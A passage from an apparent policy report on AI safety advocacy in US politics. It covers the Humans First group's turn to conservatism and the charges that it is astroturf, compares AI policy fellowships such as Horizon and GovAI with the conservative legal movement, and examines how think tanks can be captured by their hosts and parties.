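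### Humans First tries both designs

The AI group Humans First has tried both approaches, first as a nonpartisan organization and then as a conservative one. The fullest account of it is Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, which discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded the organization that created Humans First.

Part of the idea came from Joe Allen, a former concert rigger who covered technology for Steve Bannon's show, *War Room*. He worries most about transhumanism, the belief that technology can free people from human limits, which he thinks Christians in particular should oppose. He doubts that AI will destroy humanity, but he thought the people who fear that could become a popular movement. In 2025 he met Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit. By his account, they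 began discussing a group that summer, and he hoped it would attract both Trump supporters and disaffected liberals.

In January 2026, Zhang and a CAIS colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated a California group that later became Humans First. CAIS incubated the group and lent it money, which it was supposed to repay once individual donors began to give. The group called itself nonpartisan and had one coalition for the left and one for the right. Alexander McCoy led the left coalition. He is a former Marine and climate advocate who had helped organize events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

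Amy Kremer led the conservative half. She had organized some of the first Tea Party protests in 2009 and then a series of groups supporting Trump. She also helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, but did not take part in the attack. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI recommended her when people at CAIS asked him who could lead the conservatives. He thought she was unusually good at getting ordinary people to turn up.

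The early events did bring the two sides together. According to Spitfire News, Allen went on Bannon's show to promote a tour of town halls, which began in Florida, where Kremer joined him in Tallahassee. The organizers at the public launch in a New York church in March included Jeremy Ornstein, who had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a progressive climate group. Dozens of people came, including engineers from AI companies and neighbors worried about their electricity bills.

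The joint version of Humans First ended a month later, in April, when the group announced that it was now an organization of grassroots conservatives with an "America First" AI policy. Kremer became its chair. She told the Washington Examiner that the joint version had been a great idea in theory but "in reality, it just wasn't going to work", because left and right use different words and organize differently. She told Transformer that her followers wanted Trump and McCoy's wanted Harris, and that a leader who loses the trust of their own movement can't accomplish anything.

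Kremer has organized conservatives for 17 years and may well be right about them, but she has a stake in the matter because the change put her in charge. Allen disagreed with the change and left. He conceded that nonpartisanship might be a pipe dream but suggested he was willing to pursue it anyway. McCoy also left, after helping to set up the left coalition as a separate organization. The separation was still unfinished in August.

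Outside pressure also played a part, and a significant one according to Transformer. The group's critics included venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Trump adviser David Sacks, who both had influence with the president. Trump tends to distrust groups that are friendly with Democrats. Republicans also controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress that spring, so a group that wanted quick results had a strong incentive to be conservative, whatever its members thought of each other.

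The change may have been smaller day to day than it sounds, because the two coalitions already had separate leaders and audiences, much like the Republican and Democratic super PACs of Public First Action. Kremer gave up the shared name and no longer had to explain McCoy to her supporters.

### The charge that the group is a front

The critics' main accusation was astroturfing, which means creating a fake grassroots movement to hide who is behind it. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, made the case most fully there in *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. He noted that Zhang and Agarwal had not advertised their jobs at CAIS when they incorporated the group, and that CAIS had received more than $12 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder. Moskovitz is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, which grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the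 most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Schachtel described Humans First as a censorship vehicle built by the left. He was unimpressed by the change in April, writing that "you can change the wrapper on a product" but not the ideology of an authentic movement.

The Bull Moose Project, a pro-Trump advocacy group, made the charge against the whole field, accusing effective altruists of hiring enough Republicans to look bipartisan while Democrats supplied the staff, donors and agenda. The accusation that new conservative AI groups are manufactured therefore applies to anyone who takes AI safety money, and Kremer's group is the easiest example.

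Kremer denied it. She told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz had not given CAIS money for several years and that Humans First was already independent when she joined. She said the group had taken nothing from him and that she didn't know who he was. She told Transformer that she had not heard of effective altruism until a couple of months earlier.

The facts support parts of both accounts. CAIS employees created Humans First, lent it money and looked for a conservative to lead half of it, so its independence was at best very new when Kremer arrived. As of August she had not repaid the loan. She said the group would repay it over the following months but would not say how much it owed, and Humans First did not answer a question about other funders. Coefficient Giving had given CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. Whether any of that money reached Humans First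 depends on how CAIS kept its accounts, but Kremer can't fully rebut the charge without naming the loan amount and the other donors.

However, nobody has shown that Kremer's views are not her own. She has fought large technology companies since they removed Trump from their platforms, and she says reports of chatbots manipulating children drew her to the issue of AI. The protesters also seem to be real. Logan Dobson of Targeted Victory, a political consulting firm, was apparently wrong when he claimed that photographs of Humans First protesters were AI-generated. A reporter for Transformer found more than 30 people marching through heavy rain and wildfire smoke against a data center in New Jersey. Few of them knew much about Humans First beyond its name.

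Outside money has supported real conservatives before, including Marc Levin, but a conservative donor had created his job before that money arrived. With Humans First, the safety organization came first and the conservative leader, Kremer, came later. This doesn't make Kremer less sincere, but critics can point to it, and she will have to keep answering them. A founder who wants to avoid this could find a conservative donor before accepting anything from a safety funder, or publish the donors and the terms of any loan on the first day. Conservatives Concerned About the Death Penalty was similarly open, and Republican legislators still worked with it.

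### After April

Critics kept attacking the group after it became conservative, and Transformer suggests the change may have made things worse. Free-market Republicans could now object to Kremer's biography as well as the group's origins. In May, Nathan Leamer, who helps run the advocacy arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, compared her to a leader of the storming of the Bastille. In June, Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, which investigates nonprofits from the right, complained that the group raised money through a progressive platform. Leading the Future would probably have attacked any effective group that wanted strict rules, whatever its politics, but sincere Republicans who read the attacks may not take that into account.

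The new identity also made some progressives uneasy, and before the New Jersey protest they emailed its local organizer, Renee Spaziani, to object to marching with a group so close to conservative movements. Spaziani learned of Kremer's role in the January 6 rally from a journalist on the day of the protest. It didn't matter to her because her concern was the data center.

The group did become more useful on one question that matters for severe risk when, in May, it organized the Trump allies' letter on government review of powerful models. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the signatories cited biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation, and wanted mandatory approval. Mandatory approval goes further than anything in the Alliance for a Better Future's agenda, and further than even the administration officials who favored testing were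 willing to go.

The switch may explain only part of this. Bannon, the most famous signatory, had promoted the tour while the group was still nonpartisan, and he has endorsed a declaration on AI alongside Bernie Sanders. Some of the other signatories probably would have refused to sign anything from an organization that also employed a Harris supporter, though nobody has asked them. Since the switch, the group has put much of its effort into data centers, which draw crowds but have little to do with biological weapons.

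The Humans First case doesn't show whether conservatives trust their own side more than a visible alliance. The joint version lasted only about a month in public, too short to win or lose much trust. The group dropped it amid attacks from people close to the president, a change of leader and a strong incentive to please a Republican government, and no poll compared the group's standing before and after. The case is better evidence that two partisan wings are hard to hold together under attack, especially when one has much better access to the people in power. But it's only one case, and Public First Action has kept its two wings under one parent organization since 2025. A separate grassroots group, described in *Announcing Humans in Control*, is trying the cross-partisan approach again by sending volunteers to question presidential primary candidates of both parties, but it is still mostly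 recruiting.

The decision also looks different after the midterms. In April it made sense to bet on the party that controlled Washington, but Democrats will run Congress from January. The left half of Humans First had lost McCoy and had not announced an executive director when Transformer last reported on it in August.

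## Training people and placing them in government

A senator can learn about AI risk from an outside ally or from an aide. The aide is better placed to advise because bills can change overnight, leaving little time to consult a think tank. Talent programs aim to train and place such aides, who may later run a committee's staff or an agency.

A career of this kind tends to have five steps. Someone recruits a promising person, teaches them what they lack and gets them a first job in government. Someone vouches for them when a better job opens up. When their party loses power, someone employs them until they can go back. The different forms supply roughly the following.

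| Step | Ideological institution | New one-sided group | Bipartisan or nonpartisan program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Interns and junior staff who already belong to the camp | Activists and professionals worried about AI | Scientists, engineers and graduates, many without party ties |
| Training | The camp's outlook, with AI added | Mostly campaigning | How Washington works, or a research project |
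| First job | References that one party trusts, and jobs of its own | The founders' contacts | Introductions to both parties, sometimes with the salary paid |
| Promotion | A record that helps when its party makes appointments | A shorter record of the same kind | Skill, and the goodwill of former bosses |
| Return | A post at the think tank | Few jobs | Few jobs, but former fellows in many places |

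Programs differ most in whom they recruit. In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot was hiring for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank. He found it easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI than to risk hiring technical people with no policy experience. He thought the government was losing good people this way, and he later co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service to bring them in. The Foundation for American Innovation instead looks for conservatives who already work in policy and tells them they need no technical background.

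A Horizon fellow may understand how an AI model could help someone make a pathogen but need months to learn how a committee amends a bill, while a conservative fellow may know the committee chair but little about pathogens. The conservatives who made prison reform respectable also had more political than technical knowledge, but Pew and others did the technical work for them.

### Five programs

The Foundation for American Innovation runs two of the five programs compared here. R Street, where the idea of a ban on state AI laws began, runs one for congressional staff. Horizon runs another, and GovAI, an AI policy think tank that began at Yale in 2016, runs the fifth. Neither Horizon nor GovAI is aligned with a party.

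| Program | Time | Who can join | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation fellowship | Eight weeks, 2 to 4 hours a week, plus a weekend retreat | Conservative policy professionals in Washington | Meet experts and write a two-page memo |
| Foundation for American Innovation stream in MATS | 1 to 2 hours a week with a mentor, alongside research | Strong writers who know some policy and economics | Research project |
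| R Street fellowship | Six Thursday evenings | House and Senate policy staff | Discuss R Street's research |
| GovAI Washington fellowship | Three months, usually full time | People with the right to work in the US | Research project with a supervisor |
| Horizon fellowship | One or two years, full time, after about ten weeks of part-time training | Experts in AI, biotechnology and similar fields | Work in a government office or think tank |

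The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* had 20 places in the summer of 2026. The foundation lists 38 people from the previous two cohorts and their employers. Fifteen work in Congress, ten at think tanks and six at federal agencies, the White House or the Federal Reserve. All nine who work for individual members of Congress work for Republicans. Three are on the staff of Senator Cruz's Commerce Committee.

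The list is impressive, but it mostly shows whom the foundation reached. The fellowship is designed to fit around a job, so many of these people probably already had theirs. The committee's general counsel, for example, surely did not get that post through an eight-week series of lunches. The more modest benefit is that people who already have some influence learn about AI together and know whom to call afterwards. The fellowship also reaches people whom a neutral program would probably miss. One alumnus runs the Bull Moose Project, the group that accused effective altruists of hiring Republicans for show, and he would have been an unlikely applicant to Horizon.

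The syllabus has six topics, including competition with China, energy and the labor market. The "Safety & Family" topic is about children. Loss of control may come up in the overview of AI or the discussion of national security, but it has no session of its own. The program has since become the Foundation for American Innovation's *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*. It has the same six topics, with "SI" in place of "AI", although the new name sounds closer to severe risk. The foundation's standing is more evident from the speakers, who include the senior director for cyber at the National Security Council.

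R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* is the shortest of the five, at 12 hours. R Street calls it nonpartisan, and staff from either party can apply. But the sessions present R Street's own views, and recurring themes include the benefits of competition and the dangers of "picking winners and losers". One evening covers cybersecurity and national security, and another public health. A Democratic aide would learn a lot about AI and hear a well-argued case against most of the rules that safety groups want.

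MATS pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, so its applicants tend to know the subject already. Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, mentors its *FAI AI Team* stream. The suggested projects include outside auditing of AI companies, the risk of concentrated power, and "Conservative / center-right AI talent development and rapid placement". The stream may do more to reduce severe AI risk than either organization's program alone, if the researchers it attracts are willing to work on the political right.

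GovAI selects fellows for analytical ability. Applicants to its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* take a short test of abstract reasoning and then a paid work test before an interview. The three-month fellowship pays $21,000. GovAI calls the program bipartisan and says it wants people with a range of political backgrounds. GovAI's alumni, staff and affiliates have worked at the National Security Council, the Senate, Heritage and the Foundation for American Innovation, as well as at the large AI companies. That list covers everyone who has passed through GovAI in ten years, so it is weak evidence of how the Washington fellows fare.

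Horizon trains its fellows, matches them with government offices or think tanks, and pays their salaries for a year or two. Zwetsloot described the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows first spend about ten weeks, mostly online, learning who does what in Washington and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to offices and think tanks, and both sides have to agree to a match. A fellow can spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000. Horizon kept the pay below what technology companies offer partly to attract people who would later accept a government salary.

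By the summer of 2026 Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, found that everyone who had finished the fellowship so far had stayed in policy or public service. Few programs keep everyone, but this result reflects good selection at least as much as good training, because Horizon picks people who already want such careers and the figure includes think tanks.

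### Horizon and its critics

The fellowship began inside Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which put $2.87 million into the first cohort (Open Philanthropy, 2022). Zwetsloot then set up Horizon as a separate nonprofit. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Horizon was paying fellows in the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators leading on AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was working on a plan to license AI developers.

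Some objections were about ethics. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy aides through a foundation that looked independent.

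AI researchers Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University thought the network would distract Congress from bias, privacy and other present harms. Raji added that a licensing system would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies with ties to Open Philanthropy and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz.

Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship does not pursue particular policies, does not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk, and does not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon turns down donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes. Other groups had been paying for technology fellows in Congress for years. One of them, TechCongress, placed the 15 people in its 16th cohort in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*.

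The critics' best evidence was a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The same document said the program valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, so Horizon's reply about opinions is fairly convincing. But a program can still influence Congress by choosing the subjects its fellows work on, because an office with a biosecurity fellow will probably do more about biosecurity. Safety funders want that effect, while Raji and Venkatasubramanian object to it.

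The reply about donors is harder to check. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* tallies about $30 million in gifts from 2022 to 2024 in Horizon's tax-filing record. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million. Another $17.4 million came through three large charities that pass on other people's gifts, so the record doesn't name the original donors. Horizon may well have the broad base of supporters it describes, but outsiders can't confirm it from these records.

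When conservatives retold the story, they mostly dropped the left's worry about bias and privacy. The Daily Caller News Foundation opened by describing a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organization and added that the couple had given overwhelmingly to Democrats. Being neutral did not protect Horizon here, since critics from both sides used the same facts to attack it.

Horizon does not seem to have lost Republican offices over this. About two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Heritage had taken Horizon fellows too. Understaffed offices find it hard to refuse a free, skilled employee, regardless of who pays the salary.

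The same article suggested that a fellow had influenced a bill, but did not show it. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a Horizon fellow and then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. Politico's 2023 reporting did not show that any fellow had written a funder's policy into a bill either. There is slightly better evidence that fellows move into permanent government jobs. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow full time, and the Washington Examiner reported that many others received offers from the government after their fellowships.

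### The conservative legal movement

The AI programs are too young to show who will reach senior positions. Conservative lawyers have a much longer record, which Steven Teles, who co-wrote the prison reform history, described in his 2008 book *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*. When the movement began, liberals dominated the law schools and the public interest law firms. According to *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, a review of the book, Teles's main finding is that public demand for legal change does not by itself produce the trained people to bring it about, so somebody has to pay to train them years in advance.

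The John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative funder, paid for programs at elite law schools in law and economics, which studies the costs and incentives that legal rules create. The foundation had little control over how the schools used its money, but it expected economics to make lawyers friendlier to markets than most of what the schools taught, whoever ran the program. In 2000 it counted 61 former Olin fellows from Yale who had become law professors.

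That number probably makes the fellowships look more effective than they were. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Thoughts on Steven M. Teles, "The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement"* collects responses to the book from several law professors, including David Bernstein, a former Olin fellow at Yale. Teles suspected that some of the fellows would have succeeded anyway, and Bernstein called this an understatement. Yale gave financial aid only according to need, so the Olin money replaced aid that students would have received from the school. Bernstein recalled little else from the program except an annual reception. He did think economic reasoning had spread among law professors generally, but as law and economics became respectable, moderate liberals came to dominate it.

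Henry Manne, a law professor, moved between several universities and learned along the way how to raise money from conservative and libertarian donors, according to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2014). George Mason University in Virginia then made him dean of its law school, which had begun as a low-ranked local one, and gave him unusual freedom to choose its direction. He built it around a libertarian version of law and economics. In 2008 the school still followed his plan, and its faculty and rankings impressed Teles, though he thought it was too early to say whether it could rival the elite schools.

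A funder who pays for AI specialists at RAND is doing roughly what Olin did and can expect prestige but little control. Starting a conservative AI institute is closer to what Manne did and may take decades to bring prestige.

Manne's clearest result came from a third approach, a two-week economics course for sitting federal judges that his center ran from 1976 to 1998. The course was held at a beachside hotel, with all expenses paid. The lecturers included the free-market economist Milton Friedman and the liberal economist Paul Samuelson, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the instruction was "far more intense than the Florida sun". By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended, including many appointed by Democratic presidents.

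Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, obtained the attendance records and compared judges' decisions before and after the course with those of judges who had not yet attended or never did. The course was usually full and took judges in the order they applied, so the organizers could not pick sympathetic ones. After attending, judges used more economic language and voted against regulatory agencies more often, especially on labor and the environment. Trial judges also became more likely to send defendants to prison, probably because the course taught that severe punishment deters crime. The researchers can't completely rule out that judges chose to attend when their views were already changing.

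This is the best evidence that a short course can change what officials do, and the effect held across party lines. But the judges studied full time for two weeks and serve for life, so what they learned could influence their decisions for decades. Congressional staff in R Street's program get 12 hours of teaching, after work, and many will leave Congress within a few years. The judges' course was also less balanced than its list of lecturers suggested. George Priest, a regular instructor, recalled that the liberal economists were given safe topics such as supply and demand, while the conservatives taught with more force. The organizers of an AI program who wanted the same influence would have to decide whether to be equally subtle, and if they were, they would face Skaggs's question about disclosure.

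The Federalist Society, which law students founded in 1982, is a third model. Its first conference was "intellectually ambitious but organizationally modest", according to a passage from Teles in Deseret News (2025). The Society was openly for conservatives and libertarians, but it took no positions on cases or legislation and mostly held debates. Libertarians who wanted to legalize drugs could belong alongside social conservatives who did not. Students at liberal law schools met each other through the Society and stayed in touch as they became clerks, officials and judges.

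Teles calls this restraint "boundary maintenance". The organization educates and introduces people, and the members do the politics in their own names. Hollis-Brusky (2015) notes that the headquarters does not claim credit for what its members do, although the founders don't disclaim it either. This makes the Society's results hard to measure. The Society also ran Olin-funded fellowships that placed aspiring professors in law schools for a year or two. Teles, quoted in Cady (2010), found it too early to tell whether the fellowships had worked. Few people doubt the Society's influence on the courts, though. Leonard Leo, one of its leaders, helped Trump draw up his first-term lists of Supreme Court candidates. But by June 2025 the Society was facing pressure from Trump, which shows that a network can lose a president's favor.

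No AI program has quite this design. The Foundation for American Innovation's fellowship belongs to one political camp, but its host takes positions on AI bills, while Horizon takes no positions and isn't part of either camp. If a conservative AI society only held debates, a Republican aide would have less reason to fear that attending meant endorsing something. A progressive society could work the same way. This approach would probably take a long time, and the funder would have to accept that some members would argue against AI regulation.

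The legal movement also had too few volunteer lawyers in private firms. It could win a landmark case but couldn't bring enough of the follow-up cases that make governments obey the ruling. AI policy may have a similar gap, since the five programs mostly produce analysts and staff, and people in the field reported a shortage of advocacy training after the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group, closed.

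### Moving between organizations

People can move between different types of organizations during their careers. In January 2021, after about 15 years at the Texas Public Policy Foundation, Marc Levin became chief policy counsel at the nonpartisan Council on Criminal Justice, which said he would continue as a consultant to Right on Crime (Council on Criminal Justice, 2021).

He also kept his conservative connections. According to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Marc Levin*, he sits on ALEC's judiciary task force and a Federalist Society committee, and helped write principles that 14 organizations on the left and right have adopted. So the council gained someone conservatives already trusted, and the Texas foundation and its donors had paid to build that trust. The same thing happened on the left in 2019, when Inimai Chettiar moved from the progressive Brennan Center for Justice to the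 bipartisan Justice Action Network.

This suggests that a person can build standing in one camp first and take it to a bipartisan organization later. Funders could perhaps order their grants the same way. Going the other way is probably harder, because someone whose first job was at a neutral institute has never had to show loyalty to either side. But Levin and Chettiar were prominent before they moved, and a junior analyst who left Heritage for a bipartisan group might look like a defector.

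### How many appointees come from think tanks

A party record seems to matter most for the more than 4,000 political posts that a president fills. Brookings' *Assessing President Trump's second-term staffing record* (2026) found that Trump's team put loyalty above everything else when staffing his second term. Three outside groups, the America First Policy Institute, the Center for Renewing America and Heritage, had key planning roles. Fortune (2024) reported that Trump was giving senior posts to key figures in Heritage's Project 2025, such as Russell Vought, after disowning the plan during the campaign.

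In May 2025 the America First Policy Institute said that the administration had hired 73 of its alumni, according to Wikipedia's *America First Policy Institute*. They filled under 2 percent of the administration's posts, but many held top jobs, including attorney general, directors of the CIA and FBI, and secretaries of agriculture, education, housing and veterans affairs. No bipartisan organization could plausibly match this under Trump.

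The figure is limited evidence about training, because some of the institute's people already had government experience. Brooke Rollins and Linda McMahon, who helped found the institute in 2021, had both served in Trump's first administration, and both became cabinet secretaries in his second. The institute gave them somewhere to work in between. Rollins went through most of the five steps inside the conservative movement, since she had run the Texas Public Policy Foundation when it hired Levin, before she joined the White House. Companies can also employ people between administrations who later take AI posts. Michael Kratsios, whom Trump brought back to lead the White House science office, had spent much of the time in between at Scale AI.

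Counts of Trump's first-term appointees can also overstate how many came from think tanks. ProPublica built a database of nearly 3,000 appointees and found many who had worked at Heritage and similar places, but its *Think Tanks* list also includes people with much thinner connections. Rick Perry, who became energy secretary, is listed under the State Policy Network because he had given it a speech, and Kellyanne Conway is listed under the Alabama Policy Institute because of a speaking engagement. The speakers and outside lawyers need to be removed before such a total is used as evidence of a pipeline.

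A host organization also loses staff when it succeeds in placing people in government. By March 2025 the new administration had taken so many of the America First Policy Institute's leaders that the head of the Texas Public Policy Foundation stepped in as interim chief executive, according to E&E News' *Trump-aligned think tank announces new roster for 2nd term*. Some people return quickly. E&E News' *Former White House official jumps to Trump-aligned think tank* describes an energy specialist who left the institute for the White House and came back after a short stay. A small AI group that lost its two best analysts to an agency might have to close, even if it considered their placement a success.

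The next job changes will be in Congress, where the majority party hires most of the committee staff. Six of the 38 people on the Foundation for American Innovation's list work for committees or subcommittees that Republicans now run, and conservative think tanks may have to hire some of them in January 2027. Democratic chairs will be hiring at the same time, but none of the five programs is openly progressive. GovAI's next fellows arrive in Washington on January 18, and Horizon's next cohort starts work later in the year.

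## How each kind of organization can be captured

People who take jobs through these programs may later find that their employer's purpose has changed. A host can cause this by giving orders, a political party by withholding access and appointments, allies by leaving a coalition, and funders by withdrawing their money.

A group can change its position without being captured. Its analysts may have seen better evidence, or it may have accepted half of what it wants because nobody will offer the rest. A better test of capture is whether the group would have taken the same position if its host, party, ally or funder had not cared. Outsiders can rarely be sure, but there are usually signs, and staff tend to notice them first.

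### The host

Eli Lehrer ran an insurance program in Washington for the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank in Chicago and a center of climate change skepticism. In May 2012 Heartland put up a billboard in Chicago with a photograph of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, and the words "I still believe in global warming. Do you?" Heartland took it down within a day, but Insurance Journal (2012) reported that State Farm, Allied World and other insurers had withdrawn their support. Insurers have to plan for climate risk, so the ad in effect compared Lehrer's donors to a murderer. Nobody had warned the Washington office, according to the Washington Examiner's *R Street Institute promotes quirky ‘conservative conservationism’*.

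Another Heartland program damaged Lehrer's insurance program, even though Heartland had not interfered with his work. An AI project at a large think tank could be damaged in the same way by any colleague who works on something else.

The exit went well. *Climate Change Believers Split from Heartland Institute* (Weigel 2012) reported that Heartland announced the spin-off itself and urged donors to support it. All but one of the insurance team left with Lehrer to form the R Street Institute, which kept the team's subjects and free-market approach and promised not to promote climate skepticism. Leaving also freed the team from Heartland's name, which had become a liability. R Street began with five employees and $700,000 a year, and by 2025 it had about 80 employees and $15 million, according to *Eli Lehrer* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025).

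Jerry Taylor's exit was harder because his views had changed and his host's had not. He argued against climate policy during 23 years at the libertarian Cato Institute, until he concluded that some of the scientific claims he relied on were misleading and that a small chance of catastrophe justified acting. In *Ex-skeptic on the libertarian case for climate action* (Skibell, 2017), he said there was no space at Cato to argue for a carbon tax. He left in 2014 and founded the Niskanen Center.

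Cato may have been more tolerant than that suggests. Lehmann (2015), in *Can a conservative push Republicans from 'scientific denialism' to a carbon tax?*, quoted its chairman, Robert Levy, who did not endorse the tax but shared Taylor's willingness to question the usual conservative position. Levy said this after Taylor had left, when it no longer committed Cato to anything. MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, gives a hostile account in which Taylor backed the losing side in a fight over control of Cato and then raised money from left-wing foundations for a breakaway group. Both accounts could be partly true. A safety analyst who leaves a conservative think tank with money from AI safety donors should expect similar accusations.

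Taylor kept his expertise and gained the freedom to use it, but he lost the standing that Cato had given him. In a 2017 interview, he said he believed that 40 to 50 House Republicans privately wanted climate action, but he also called President Trump ignorant and brutal, which would not have helped him reach them. E&E News' *Cato closes its climate shop; Pat Michaels is out* describes the end of Cato's climate program, which had kept up the skeptical argument, so a specialist who had stayed loyal to that argument would also have lost the job.

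The departures from Heritage were larger and angrier. On October 30, 2025, its president, Kevin Roberts, released a video defending the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, who had given a friendly interview to the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. Roberts later apologized. Three board members resigned, and on December 22 former Vice President Mike Pence's group, Advancing American Freedom, announced it had hired 13 Heritage scholars and staff. Heritage said it had already fired two of them, including John Malcolm, the head of its legal center, and accused them of taking intellectual property, according to The Washington Times (2025).

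The lawyers had not caused the scandal, but it affected their work within days. Josh Blackman, a law professor who edited Heritage's guide to the Constitution, said that contributors refused to sign copies of the book and that some judges would no longer recommend Heritage's academy for law clerks. The lawyers who left still had the name that mattered most to conservative lawyers, that of Edwin Meese, Ronald Reagan's attorney general, who gave his blessing to a new Meese Institute at Pence's group.

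They also kept their salaries, with unusual help. *A rift in MAGA has top Heritage Foundation officials leaving* (McCammon, 2025) reports that Pence's group raised $13 million in two weeks, toward a goal of $15 million, to help pay them for three years. That goal comes to about $5 million a year for 13 people. An AI specialist whose host turns toxic may not have a former vice president to raise money for them, so a funder who pays for hosted staff might want to set aside money to help them leave.

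The people who left lost access to the president's circle. Donald Trump Jr. called them "Trump-hating RINOs" (Republicans in name only). Jewish Insider counted more than 20 former employees who had joined Pence's group. Heritage could replace the staff more easily than it could win back the judges. The Washington Times (2025) reported that it refilled several posts within two days, and Heritage said that contributions had grown 57 percent.

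Heritage has long required its employees to speak with "one voice" on policy. The rule helps an AI analyst who has won the internal argument, because the whole institution then takes the analyst's side, but it silences one who has lost. An analyst can ask about such a rule before accepting a job. Later signs are subtler:

- Outside partners start asking about the host's other programs.
- Managers want to see drafts they used to ignore.
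- The project endorses things outside its subject, as Right on Crime did with the White House events facility.

### The party

A party has no formal authority over a think tank, but the party's leaders control the meetings, appointments and bills that make the think tank useful. The White House's campaign against state AI laws is the best test so far of what happens to a hosted expert when the party's leader opposes the expert's position.

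By December 2025 Congress had twice refused to override state AI laws, the second time by leaving the provision out of the annual defense bill. President Trump then prepared to act by executive order. According to Axios' *MAGA scrambles to influence Trump's AI executive order* (2025), conservatives who disliked the leaked draft sent the White House two alternatives, written with some input from AI and family groups on the right. One would have made "human flourishing" the main objective of national AI policy. Wes Hodges of Heritage publicly defended it and said it was extreme to strike down every state law because of "a few bad apples".

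Trump signed an order aimed at state laws that week. Heritage legal fellows Jipping and Malcolm argued in *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far* that a national policy should respect federalism instead of weakening it further. Heritage later fired Malcolm, but no reporting connects his firing to AI. So a conservative host did let its experts disagree with the president in their own names, at least for a while.

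The order's supporters had promised to leave child safety laws alone, according to an opinion piece published by the Institute for Family Studies, a member of the Alliance for a Better Future's council. The White House then told Utah lawmakers that a Republican AI bill, which also covered risks at leading AI labs, was "unfixable", and the bill died. Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned", according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). A month later, Axios reported similar pressure on Republican bills in Nebraska and Tennessee.

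Republican lawmakers who wanted AI rules had to decide whether to cross the White House. An expert whose usefulness depends on those lawmakers feels the same pressure, without anyone having to fire an analyst. By spring 2026, the pressure was becoming more systematic. Axios reported that Innovation Council Action, a group backed by Trump's adviser David Sacks, planned to score members of Congress on their support for the president's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to support or oppose.

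Angry party leaders can also force people out of their jobs. Paul Dans built Heritage's Project 2025, a plan and a list of recruits for the next Republican administration. Fortune (2024) reported that he left Heritage in the summer of 2024 after Trump's campaign came to see the project as a burden. Dans had spent more than two years preparing to serve a Trump administration, but his loyalty did not protect him.

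One early sign of party capture is that critics start blaming advisers for the leader's decisions. After Trump signed the order, Steve Bannon accused Sacks of misleading the president, according to a message quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). Safety advocates in Utah also aimed their billboards at Sacks. Blaming advisers may be a shrewd way to leave the president room to change his mind, but it becomes capture when an expert can no longer criticize a policy that is clearly the president's own. Another sign is that an organization holds back a report until the White House has announced its view, although outsiders will almost never see this.

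Following the party closely doesn't guarantee a consistent position either. In September 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described Trump as "all gas, no brakes" on AI. Three months earlier, Adam Thierer of R Street, a critic of regulation, thought the administration's first priority had become "taking down Anthropic" (R Street Institute, *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, 2026). An analyst who agreed with the White House all year would have had to contradict some of their own papers.

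### Allies

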